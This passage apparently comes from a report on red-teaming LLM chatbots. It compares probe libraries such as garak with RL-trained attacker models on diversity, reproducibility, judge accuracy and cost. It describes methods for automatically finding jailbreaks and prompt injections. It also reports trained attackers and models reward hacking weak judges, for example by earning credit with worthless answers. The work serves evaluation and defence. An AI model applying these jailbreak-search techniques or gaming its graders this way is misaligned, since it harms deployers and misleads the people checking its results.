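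The smaller steps also delayed the loss of variety, partly because the attacker took longer to become effective. At a similar success rate of 50–60%, its average ADR was 0.71, compared with 0.87 with full-size steps. Slower training therefore doesn't clearly make an equally successful attacker more varied.

Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward for success alone. In all 72 attacker updates of the three original runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. In the new runs, an attack that resembled an earlier success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled an earlier failure. GRPO rewards attacks that succeed more often than the rest of their group, so each update pushes the attacker towards the kinds of attack that already work best.

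A moderate advantage is enough. Between updates 7 and 12 of the version with a learning defender, attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 35% of the time, and the others 21%. Suppose, as a simplification, that each update changes the share of each kind of attack in proportion to its success rate. An opening that starts with 10% of the attacks would have about 80% after seven updates, since

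$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\left(\frac{0.35}{0.21}\right)^{7}\approx 4,$$

and odds of 4 to 1 are a share of 80%. The other attacks would work as well as before, but the attacker would rarely send them. Something similar happened in the experiment. The most common opening began at most 16% of attacks in the middle of training and over 80% by the end, when the alternatives still succeeded about half the time.

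The evidence for this cause is indirect, because Tava ran each version only once and never changed the reward. Tava did rule out some alternatives. The program that picked which attacks to train on chose a representative sample, and narrowing continued when all the updates were small. A shift between tactic families can't be the whole explanation either, because in one of the original runs the attacks became more evenly spread across families while the attacks within each family grew more alike. A tester who looked only at the spread across families would have thought that coverage was improving.

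Tava's two papers count training iterations differently. The original counts rounds, each with two attacker updates, while the follow-up counts individual updates, so the follow-up's ADR of 0.891 at "iteration 12" is from round 6. This explains most of the gap between that value and the 0.61 to 0.63 that the original reports for round 12. At round 12, the comparable version in the follow-up had an ADR of 0.552, or 0.516 on newly drawn attacks.

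That is still about 0.1 lower than in the original runs, because the follow-up used a separate run. The three original runs ended within about 0.02 of one another, which made the outcome look more predictable than it is. In the follow-up, two versions differed by 0.16 after two updates, even though their settings had been identical until then, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

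### Rewarding attacks for being new

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to make the attacks more varied by adding a training bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. The average distance between attacks rose only from 0.30 to 0.34, and the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker mostly varied the pretext, using documentaries and training courses as well as novels, but still presented the request as part of a fictional or professional project. A larger bonus made its output incoherent. Another method, which balances changes in entropy during training, kept the success rate at 83.8% but left the distance at 0.30.

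They conclude that the collapse happens at the level of strategy and that the reward has to value new strategies. The curiosity-driven method does something close to this by adding rewards for novelty to the usual objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)+\sum_i\lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus. Each $B_i$ is a novelty reward, and the weights $\lambda_i$ set how much novelty counts relative to success. One novelty reward compares the wording of a new attack with that of every earlier attack in the run, by counting the short word sequences they share. The other compares embeddings. An attack earns less reward each time the attacker repeats it, even if it still works. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus doesn't depend on earlier attacks, so an attacker can satisfy either one while cycling through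 the same few successful attacks.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming* tested the method with an attacker of only 137 million parameters. When the target's task was to continue a piece of text, the attacker succeeded as often as one trained with plain reinforcement learning and wrote much more varied attacks. When the target's task was to follow instructions, the attacker also succeeded more often, probably because effective attacks were harder to find and exploration helped. Raising the KL penalty instead of adding novelty rewards increased variety but reduced success, and raising the attacker's temperature produced less variety than the novelty rewards did.

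A chat version of Llama 2 had given no toxic answers to an existing set of test prompts, but the curious attacker found 196 prompts whose answers the judge counted as toxic. Some of the printed examples are fairly mild. In one, the target tells the user that becoming a doctor isn't realistic because the user is a language model, and the judge puts the probability of toxicity at 94%. That answer is strange and a little rude, but few developers would call it a serious failure. Rewarding novelty can lead an attacker to collect a variety of the judge's mistakes as well as the target's.

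The novelty weights also need tuning. If they are too high, the attacker can get more reward for novelty than for success. The right weights may depend on the model and the task.

### Setting the goals separately

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI first have a language model write a long list of goals, each with a criterion that a judge model can check. The language model can also derive goals from attacks that people wrote earlier. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives. The variety comes from the goals, so the attacker doesn't have to discover it.

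To vary the tactics as well, they had the attacker make several attempts at each goal in sequence. It could see its earlier attempts $p_0,\dots,p_{T-1}$, and it earned more if the new one, $p_T$, both succeeded and differed from the most similar of them:

$$R_{\mathrm{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p_t),\,\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p_T)\big),\qquad \phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p)=\phi(p)-\phi(p)P.$$

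The matrix $P$ picks out the part of an embedding that reflects the goals. Subtracting that part leaves a rough description of the attack's style, so the attacker gains little by changing only the subject. Beutel and colleagues also had to penalise length, because padding an attack with arbitrary text was an easy way to make it look different.

They tested the method on jailbreaking GPT-4 Turbo and compared it with plain reinforcement learning and with curiosity rewards. In both diversity columns, higher numbers mean more variety.

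| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Separate goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of plain reinforcement learning, but its style diversity was almost ten times as high. The curiosity rewards did worse on both measures here, though their success rate varied enormously across three training runs. Beutel and colleagues add that the curiosity-trained attacker's prompts looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their diversity score.

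These success rates count any answer that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. Beutel and colleagues also checked how often the answer met the goal that the attacker had received. The attacker with separate goals and a single attempt met its goal 15% of the time, the versions with several attempts did so 3% of the time, and plain reinforcement learning never did. During training, the reward was the average of the moderation score and a score for the goal's own criterion, and the attacker mostly learned to raise the moderation score, which was easier. The method therefore improved tactic coverage much more than goal coverage, because the attacker found more varied ways to get unsafe text but seldom got the text specified in the goal.

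Indirect prompt injections gave a cleaner test than jailbreaks because each success met its assigned goal. No general classifier can recognise a successful injection, since the same answer might be exactly what another user wanted, so the reward for success came entirely from each goal's own criterion. The trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, which is less often than with jailbreaks but far more often than the untrained attacker's 2%. Their overall diversity was almost as high as the untrained attacker's (0.20 to 0.21, against 0.23). The drawbacks are a complicated reward whose parts need balancing and results that vary a good deal between training runs.

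### Sampling in proportion to reward

Novelty rewards encourage variety, but the underlying objective still favours the single best attack. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) changes that objective. It uses a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. In the earlier example, attack A succeeds 90% of the time and attack B succeeds 80% of the time. Instead of always sending A, a GFlowNet should send A in $0.9/1.7$, or 53%, of cases and B in the other 47%. This keeps B in use and lowers the average success rate only slightly, from 90% to about 85%.

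The difficulty is that the exact probability of an attack $x$ is $R(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of every possible text. Nobody can calculate that sum. An earlier GFlowNet attacker learned an estimate of $Z$ during training, but errors in the estimate made training unstable and could themselves cause collapse. Kwon and colleagues compare two attacks at a time, so that $Z$ cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1,x_2)=\left[\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2.$$

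If the attacker writes A three times as often as B but A's reward is only 1.125 times B's, the loss is positive and training makes A less frequent relative to B. Kwon and colleagues prove that the average loss reaches zero only when the attacker writes every attack in proportion to its reward. The comparisons require little extra computation because they reuse probabilities and rewards that training needs anyway.

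An attacker that samples texts in proportion to their reward can go wrong when many texts are worthless. Suppose one good attack earns 0.9 and a thousand pieces of gibberish earn 0.01 each. The gibberish earns 10 in total, so the attacker would send the good attack only 8% of the time. Real judges can score gibberish even higher. Kwon and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers may give it 0.2 or 0.3, so their training method withholds the reward from any text whose least likely words are too improbable. The method also ignores pairs of attacks when the difference between their rewards is too small to distinguish from noise.

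The paper reports 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for the earlier GFlowNet method, at a success rate of 92%. This is a large gain in variety with little apparent loss of effectiveness, though it depends on choosing sensible thresholds for the two filters. The filter for improbable words may also exclude real attacks that look odd, such as encoded text. The reward is still a toxicity score, so the method finds many more ways to get toxic text but doesn't search for other failures.

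### What each method leaves out

A probe library leaves out tactics that nobody has recorded yet, as well as known tactics in wordings that happen to work on one particular target. The chat version of Llama 2 passed a fixed set of prompts but failed on others that a tiny attacker model found by trial and error, though some of those failures were mild. A library also covers failures that a simple rule can recognise, such as invented software packages, better than failures that are harder to detect, such as bad mortgage advice.

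A trained attacker misses failures that its judge doesn't reward and attacks that succeed less often than the ones it mainly uses. In Tava's original runs, role play, disguised wording and false claims of authority together made up less than 3% of the successful attacks at the end of training. They had been rare from the start, and the reward did little to encourage them. If the bank used this attacker, it would learn very little about whether a customer could get account details by posing as an employee. A library with even one mediocre probe for that tactic would at least test it.

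Neither method supplies goals specific to the bank, such as getting the chatbot to show one customer another customer's balance. Someone at the bank has to write each goal and decide what counts as a success. With the method of Padmakumar and colleagues, a plain description of the goal would be enough to start generating attacks. But some of their unseen goals scored zero because of faulty instructions, so the team should read what the large model has written before taking a low score as evidence that the chatbot resists the attacks.

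## Reproducibility: whether the same test gives the same result

Suppose the bank's chatbot fails 12% of a scan in March, and an auditor wants to check that figure in April. The auditor could replay the test by sending the same inputs and scoring the answers with the same judge. They could instead repeat the whole procedure from its description, training a new attacker if the original test used one. Or they could use different attacks and a different judge to see whether the results support the same conclusion, for example that the chatbot reveals its system prompt too easily.

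A test is easy to repeat with a probe library but harder with a trained attacker, because a second training run can produce a different attacker, as Tava's follow-up run did. Agreement between different methods is the most useful result for the bank, since customers won't send the library's exact prompts or have their conversations scored by its judge.

### What the tester has to record

An auditor can only replay or repeat a test if the original tester kept good records. A trained attacker needs more of them.

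| | Scan with a probe library | Additional records for a trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Library version, probes, exact prompts | Starting model, final weights, training goals, random seeds |
| Target | Model version, system prompt, filters, temperature | Every target used in training |
| Judge | Version, instructions, success threshold | The reward used in training |
| Budget | Answers per prompt | Queries per goal, stopping rule, how the tester chose the final attack |

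Nguyen and colleagues add that when an attack produces several answers, testers should say which one the judge scored. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the accompanying code. Readers usually can't fill these gaps unless the tester logged every attempt.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreaks from their written descriptions and test each one under conditions close to those in the original paper. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, ranging from 16 points lower to 20 points higher.

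Five of the attacks were built in two versions, one from the paper alone and one that also drew on the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The papers had reported an average of 77.0%, so the versions built with code did better than the originals. For one elaborate attack, the two versions differed by almost 49 percentage points. The code mostly supplied small details, such as default settings and formatting rules. A trained attacker depends on many more choices than most of these jailbreaks, so it is probably even harder to rebuild from a paper alone.

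### Why the same inputs can give a different score

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, ran a set of 17 probes, fixed in advance, ten times against each of four small programs that imitate chatbots with different defences. All ten runs gave identical counts, because the programs contain no language model and always give the same response to the same request. Maiorano expects the counts to vary with real models.

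If a probe sends 100 prompts to a chatbot and each has a 10% chance of causing a failure, the expected number of failures is 10, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times0.1\times0.9}=3$. Two scans of an unchanged chatbot could plausibly give failure rates of 7% and 13%. If instead ten of the prompts always cause a failure and the other 90 never do, every scan gives exactly 10%. Most probes will fall between these extremes. The bank's team can estimate the variation by running the scan several times before it changes anything.

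Temperature also affects reproducibility, but its effect depends on the score. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models under 49 sampling settings. The average success rate of a single answer (ASR) stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 answers (ASR@49) rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. An auditor who used a different temperature might therefore reproduce the ASR but not the ASR@49.

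Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, though a hosted model may still answer slightly differently between runs. If the bank deploys the model at a higher temperature, tests at zero may not show how the chatbot behaves with customers.

### One set of answers, two scores

Suppose a target gives 100 answers, 20 of which contain harmful help, and two judges score them. One judge is a keyword rule that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The other is a language model that reads the whole answer.

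| Kind of answer | Number | Successes by keyword rule | Successes by model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock phrase | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, but no stock phrase | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Harmful help | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Harmful help after an apology | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 20 |

The same answers give an ASR of 45% or 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of the judge as

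$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. The keyword rule has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.375, which gives $0.75\times0.2+0.375\times0.8=0.45$.

The model judge's labels give the true rate of 20% despite four mistakes, because it marks two successes as failures and two failures as successes. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual labels are correct, and developers need correct labels to find the fault.

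Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger gap. They translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three small open models. The success rate was 96.0% when scored by a keyword rule and 2.7% when scored by a language model. They read 50 of the final answers from one target and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The judges may not all have scored the same answers, so the gap might not be entirely due to the choice of judge.

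### How garak's detectors compare with a model judge

Erez and colleagues carried out the most detailed check of this kind on a probe library. They ran 25 attack categories from garak 0.13.2 three times each against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, with the temperature set to zero. Two judges scored each of the about 23,000 answers. One was garak's default detector for that category, usually a pattern-matching rule, and the other was the language model Grok-4.1, with general instructions about what counts as success.

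Erez and colleagues flagged 22 of the 25 categories because the two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in each. In six categories, the judges disagreed on more than half of the answers. The highest rate was 97%, in the category that tests whether a model goes along with false claims.

A third model, GPT-5.2, checked the answers in the 22 flagged categories without seeing the earlier verdicts, because disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. Overall, it agreed with garak's detectors 72% of the time and with Grok-4.1 89% of the time.

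| Category | garak's detectors | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Invented packages | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| Terminal control codes | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Repeating memorised text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |

The rules did well when a program could search for a particular string or name, but very badly when the verdict depended on the answer's meaning. They beat Grok-4.1 in four categories. Replacing 17 of the detectors and keeping the rest gave the best overall result, 89.9%. On controversial topics, neither judge did much better than chance, which may be because the probe's criteria for success were unclear.

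These percentages depend on the accuracy of GPT-5.2's verdicts. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 may also share some mistakes that a rule wouldn't make, which would make Grok-4.1 look better than it is.

Erez and colleagues then put an uncertainty range around each ASR. If a judge agrees with GPT-5.2 on a share $a$ of the answers, the range is

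$$\mathrm{ASR}\pm(1-a).$$

They report ranges of up to ±33 points. That maximum seems inconsistent with the 59.5% for controversial topics, which would give about ±40. Either way, the formula describes the worst case, in which all the judge's errors push the score in the same direction. In the worked example above, the model judge's errors cancelled out completely.

The results also apply to one version of garak, and the maintainers have released newer ones. The bank's team could do a smaller check of the same kind on its own scan by labelling a random sample of answers from each category.

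In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) compared garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, and labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand. They found error rates of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. One rule counted any answer containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, including an answer that offered to produce unethical content. Giskard's judge, itself a model, marked a proper refusal to help with hacking as a failure because another model had generated an unfounded requirement that answers include a way to report problems.

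### Why a weak judge does more harm in training

A judge's false positives raise the measured attack success rate more when the attacker gets more attempts. Suppose the target never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If the errors are independent, the judge will flag at least one of 100 answers with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, which gives an ASR@100 of about 63%.

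*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports this effect in real attacks. Of 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, human labellers considered only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced sample of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. The sample contained few plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so this doesn't mean that judges are wrong half the time in an ordinary scan. But an attacker that searches for high scores collects difficult cases like these.

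In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes thousands of random alterations to a request had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after a correction for false positives. Requiring several flagged answers for each goal made the results more reliable. A panel of judges helped less, because the judges sometimes nearly all made the same mistake.

Reinforcement learning amplifies scoring errors more than repeated sampling does, because each undeserved reward trains the attacker to send more attacks of the same kind. The attackers that NVIDIA trained on single goals learned to ask for harmless scripts in this way.

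Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's errors a model learns to exploit. They trained a small model to solve mathematics problems, with a language-model judge deciding whether each answer was correct. Beforehand, they taught the model to produce occasional worthless answers of 14 kinds, such as a single bracket. For each kind they calculated its exposure,

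$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat{p}\times\mathrm{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers in each training step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the model produces that kind of answer and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. In 12 of the 36 main runs the model learned to exploit the judge, and each time it started with the kind of answer that had the highest exposure. That kind also had the highest FPR in only six of the 12.

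The same reasoning should apply to an attacker. Suppose it writes 256 attacks per step, 2% of them are of one worthless kind, and the judge wrongly accepts half of those. The worthless attacks then earn about 2.6 rewards per step. If 0.5% of the attacks target a real weakness and half of those succeed, they earn only 0.64 rewards per step. Training will probably reinforce the worthless kind first.

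Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare. GRPO gives a rare success extra weight, whether or not the judge was right to reward it. Successes are also rare against a well-defended target, so a weak judge may do the most damage on the targets most worth testing.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model will exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model exploited a related judge in only one run of three, although that judge was less accurate, at 93.3%. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. These numbers won't apply directly to red teaming, because the judges graded mathematics and a control model that hadn't learned the worthless answers didn't exploit the judge at all.

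A weak judge also makes training harder to repeat. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judge errors in reinforcement learning, includes a mathematics experiment in which training collapsed for five of ten random seeds, so a team that ran it once could have got either result.

### False wins at a real bank

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia train an attacker against the filters around a financial-services model. When they checked early results by hand, the reward had sometimes counted more successes than they could confirm. For example, a filter might have been offline, or the judge might have misclassified a refusal.

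They want the reward to distinguish stronger attacks from weaker ones, reflect a real failure of the filters, and give credit only for the goal that the attacker received.

One target is a detector for personal data. The attacker has to disguise a given piece of data, such as a phone number, so that the detector misses it. The easiest way to evade the detector is to leave the number out, so the attacker earns no reward unless the number is present.

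That check can report data that is missing or overlook data that is present. In a test with 800 cases, an older language-model check wrongly reported the data as present in 13.5% of the cases where it was missing, compared with 2.5% for the best newer method. A stricter method, which transcribes the text and looks for a match, missed 19% of the data that was there, so the attacker would have received no credit for many valid disguises.

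The attacker can also get credit for the wrong failure. If the goal is to make the chatbot give unlicensed investment advice, a reply that leaks a customer's email address is bad but doesn't meet the goal. The researchers picked out 274 supposed successes where the explanation from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, suggested this kind of mistake. One researcher reviewed all 274 and found that none had met its goal. A different judge, Jev, rejected 223 of them.

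The cases were chosen because they looked suspicious, so they don't show how common such errors are. Jev may also be too strict, since it confirmed only about two-thirds of the successes that Opus had recorded in a larger set. Some of those successes may have been Opus's errors, though. A third judge, trained on Opus's verdicts, agreed with Opus 92.3% of the time, but it may have learned Opus's mistakes.

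Liu, Kemik and colleagues recommend giving an attack no credit and leaving it out of the training update if the target returns nothing or the program can't read the judge's verdict. They also recommend giving the judge the criterion for the chosen goal, so that it can reject a success that belongs to another goal. They haven't yet trained an attacker with the improved judge, so it isn't known how much better its attacks would be.

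People still need to read some of the attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which also reports reward hacking in a trained attacker, recommends this alongside scoring rules that match real success. But a small sample may not be enough to validate a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on a small subset agreed with people 80% of the time on that subset, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set. Scoring the final results with a judge that wasn't used in training, as Padmakumar and colleagues did for their unseen goals, gives some further protection.

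### When two success rates are comparable

The bank may have to choose between two models whose suppliers each report an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and each test measures it accurately. They liken a mismatch in quantities to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one.

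Tests often give different results because they allow different numbers of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. One rewrites the request repeatedly, and the other, DeepInception, wraps it in layers of fiction. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with a single answer. When both methods were allowed at most five answers, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also left rewriting with one starting point instead of five, so the number of answers doesn't explain the whole reversal.

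A fair comparison should also include plain requests, with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, but the jailbreak method may have added very little beyond repeating the plain request.

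Even with the same attacks and budget, a judge's errors can make one target look safer than another. Suppose half the attacks on models A and B succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For A, it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. For B, it recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30%, which gives 60%. The bank would choose A even though the two models are equally vulnerable to these attacks. To rule this out, the tester has to measure both kinds of judging error separately for each model.

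The results from Brokman and colleagues show how far scores can differ between tools. These are the jailbreak success rates that four scanners reported for the same four models in 2024.

| Scanner | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

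GPT-4o was 55% vulnerable in garak's test and 8% vulnerable in Giskard's. The scanners used different attacks and judges, so the gap doesn't mean that either number is wrong. Llama 3 8B had the lowest vulnerability rate in three of the scanners and the second lowest in Giskard. Changing the method can therefore change the percentages without changing the conclusion about which model resists jailbreaks best.

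Testers can also vary the settings of one attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best version of an attack failed on some requests where other versions succeeded. It recommends reporting results across versions.

### What outsiders can repeat

Anyone can download an old version of garak and run its static probes. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test in which it had an 84% success rate against GPT-5.1. Publishing the attacker's weights would help, but an outsider would also need the same targets, judges and simulated tasks.

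Using a public probe library doesn't keep the tested model from changing. Companies update and withdraw hosted models, sometimes without notice, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested only models with downloadable weights partly for this reason. The paper also reports that sending harmful requests to commercial models for judging often led to account suspensions. A hosted judge model may change too, which could shift a score even if the chatbot and the attacks stay the same. The bank can detect such a shift by keeping the chatbot's old answers and having the current judge score them again.

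Replays can reveal a change in the target too. If the bank hasn't changed its chatbot but the failure rate on a fixed set of prompts jumps, the supplier may have changed the model behind it.

Outsiders can still test a company's conclusion with their own attacks. Gray Swan's attacks, for example, supported OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection better than its predecessor, although they showed a smaller improvement. A customer learns more from this than from a second run of OpenAI's test, even though it doesn't reproduce OpenAI's figure.

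### Replaying a trained attacker's attacks

Testers can answer much of this criticism by saving a trained attacker's attacks and replaying them like a probe library. A second tester then needs neither the attacker nor its training settings. If the developer also publishes the target's answers, outsiders can score them with a better judge.

The saved attacks need a fresh baseline because the attacker kept only those that succeeded. Suppose it writes 1,000 attacks, each with a 20% chance of success, and saves the 200 that succeed. Replaying those 200 against the same target will produce only about 40 successes. A team that expected 200 might wrongly conclude that the target had become much safer. Before testing a new version, the team should replay the saved attacks several times on the old version and use those results as the baseline.

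The attacks may also work only on the model they were found on. When Fang and colleagues ran their rebuilt jailbreaks against ten models, one jailbreak succeeded on every request to Qwen3-14B and on none to GPT-OSS-120B. Attacks saved from tests on one model could make another look safe only because its weaknesses are different.

The main drawback of replaying saved attacks is that the attacker can't try another wording when a new filter blocks one. For this reason, Anthropic's replay of old attacks made its progress look greater than it was.

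Rewording saved attacks recovers a little of what is lost by replaying them. Maiorano had a language model write 300 paraphrases of a set of fixed attacks and sent them to a filter that looks for known phrases. The filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 points for attempts to extract the system prompt. The paraphrases can also be saved and replayed, but the model wrote them without seeing how the filter responded, so they test only whether the defence depends on particular wording.

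## Cost: what a test and a found failure cost

A scan with a probe library can cost less than $20, while training an attacker can take hundreds of hours on expensive hardware. Once trained, though, the attacker may find failures much faster. Which method is cheaper depends on how many failures the bank's team wants to find and how different they have to be.

The cost of a test comes from building the attacks or training the attacker, running the attacks on the target, judging the answers, and paying people to check the results and keep the test up to date.

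### The price of a scan

Erez and colleagues priced one garak scan of up to 1,800 samples, with garak's own detectors judging the answers, at $14.86 in one place in their paper and $14.38 in another. Having the language model Grok-4.1 judge every answer added $5.25, so running the target was still the largest expense. Replacing only the weakest detectors achieved most of the gain in accuracy for $0.15 or $1.66, depending on how many they replaced.

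Prompts from one attack category, which hides instructions in long documents, used about 47% of the input tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for). A team with a small budget could start by sending fewer of those prompts.

Human review soon costs more than the scan. If each label takes a minute and the labeller's time costs $60 an hour, checking 200 answers by hand, as Erez and colleagues did, costs $200, more than ten times the price of the scan. The bank pays nothing to build the library only because garak's contributors have already built it.

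### The price of a reliable jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, priced the harder task of finding universal jailbreaks. These are attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area, such as explosives or hacking. The team combined 67 attack components, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 static attacks.

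Finding a universal jailbreak with random combinations cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If one exists, an attacker using the same method would have to spend an estimated $14,200 at least to find it, with 95% confidence. That lower bound is the same for every model and area where no jailbreak was found, so it can't show which of them is hardest to break.

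Screening accounts for much of the low price. In the cost model, the attacker first tries each combination on 8 requests and runs the full test of 103 requests only if the combination works on at least 4. This cuts the estimated cost of a chemical-weapons jailbreak for Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102. An attack that works 75% of the time would fail the screen only about 3% of the time.

These prices assume that the attacker already has the toolkit, and they don't include experts' time. Of 500 combinations that experts put together, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of 1,000 random combinations. But the experts mostly found stronger attacks on the same weak points, so the extra jailbreaks may not have revealed many new faults.

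### The price of training

Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker on two machines, each with eight H100 GPUs, which are specialised chips used for AI. Each pass through the training data took about 15 hours, or 240 GPU-hours. Their best attacker needed three passes, or 720 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,200 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

One machine did the training and the other ran the judge, so judging took half of the hardware. For the best attacker, the same model was both judge and target. The $2,200 covers only one successful run. The researchers also tried other targets, judges and rewards, and some runs collapsed. A team starting from scratch would have to pay for its failed runs too.

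The targets in that study were open models. If the target is a commercial model, the team also pays for every attack made during training. NVIDIA's training used five attacks on each of 36,220 prompts, or about 181,000 queries per pass. At an assumed one cent per query, those queries would cost roughly $1,800, more than twice as much as the GPUs.

GPT-Red's training was on a much larger scale, but Wallace and colleagues give neither a price nor a number of GPU-hours.

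Searching without training can also be expensive. *AgenticRed* (2026), which searches for better designs of attack system, reports a five-day run that used 360 GPU-hours on three kinds of GPU, and puts its cost at $500 to $1,000. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent writes and revises attack strategies using only commercial models. Two runs cost $115.85, and testing each further model costs $1 to $3. Judging took 54% to 72% of the money because three models scored every answer.

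The *AutoRISE* paper describes this as two orders of magnitude cheaper than earlier methods, including ones that train an attacker. At $3 per GPU-hour, it is about 19 times cheaper than NVIDIA's best run. To be 100 times cheaper, it would have to be compared with a training run of about 3,900 GPU-hours.

### Cost per confirmed failure

A single formula can combine these costs. Let $F$ be the fixed cost of building the test, $S$ the number of confirmed failures it finds, $c$ the cost of one attempt, and $p$ the share of attempts that lead to a confirmed failure. Then

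$$\text{cost per confirmed failure}=\frac{F}{S}+\frac{c}{p}.$$

*TRACE* (2026) uses the second term alone, dividing the average budget per goal by the success rate. The formula's result is no more accurate than the figure for $c$, which should include writing the attack, running the target, judging the answer and any human review.

Counting only queries to the target can leave out many of the model calls a test requires. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) also counts the other calls. In the first stage of its tests, TAP made about 39 calls per starting request to write and select attacks, while PAIR made 7. TAP made slightly fewer calls to the judge than PAIR did (5.9 versus 7.6). *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many published comparisons let each method keep its own search settings, so the budgets differ and the success rates are hard to compare directly.

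Here is an example with invented numbers. A probe library has no fixed cost, each attempt costs $0.01, and 0.2% of attempts find a failure, so each failure found costs an average of $0.01/0.002, or $5. A trained attacker costs $500 to train and $0.02 per attempt, and 10% of its attempts find a failure. Each failure it finds costs an average of $0.20 plus a share of the $500.

| Failures found | Library, cost per failure | Trained attacker, cost per failure |
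|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $500.20 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $50.20 |
| 105 | $5.00 | $4.96 |
| 1,000 | $5.00 | $0.70 |

The trained attacker becomes cheaper than the library after about 105 failures. If the bank's team needs only one convincing example to show its supplier, the library is much cheaper.

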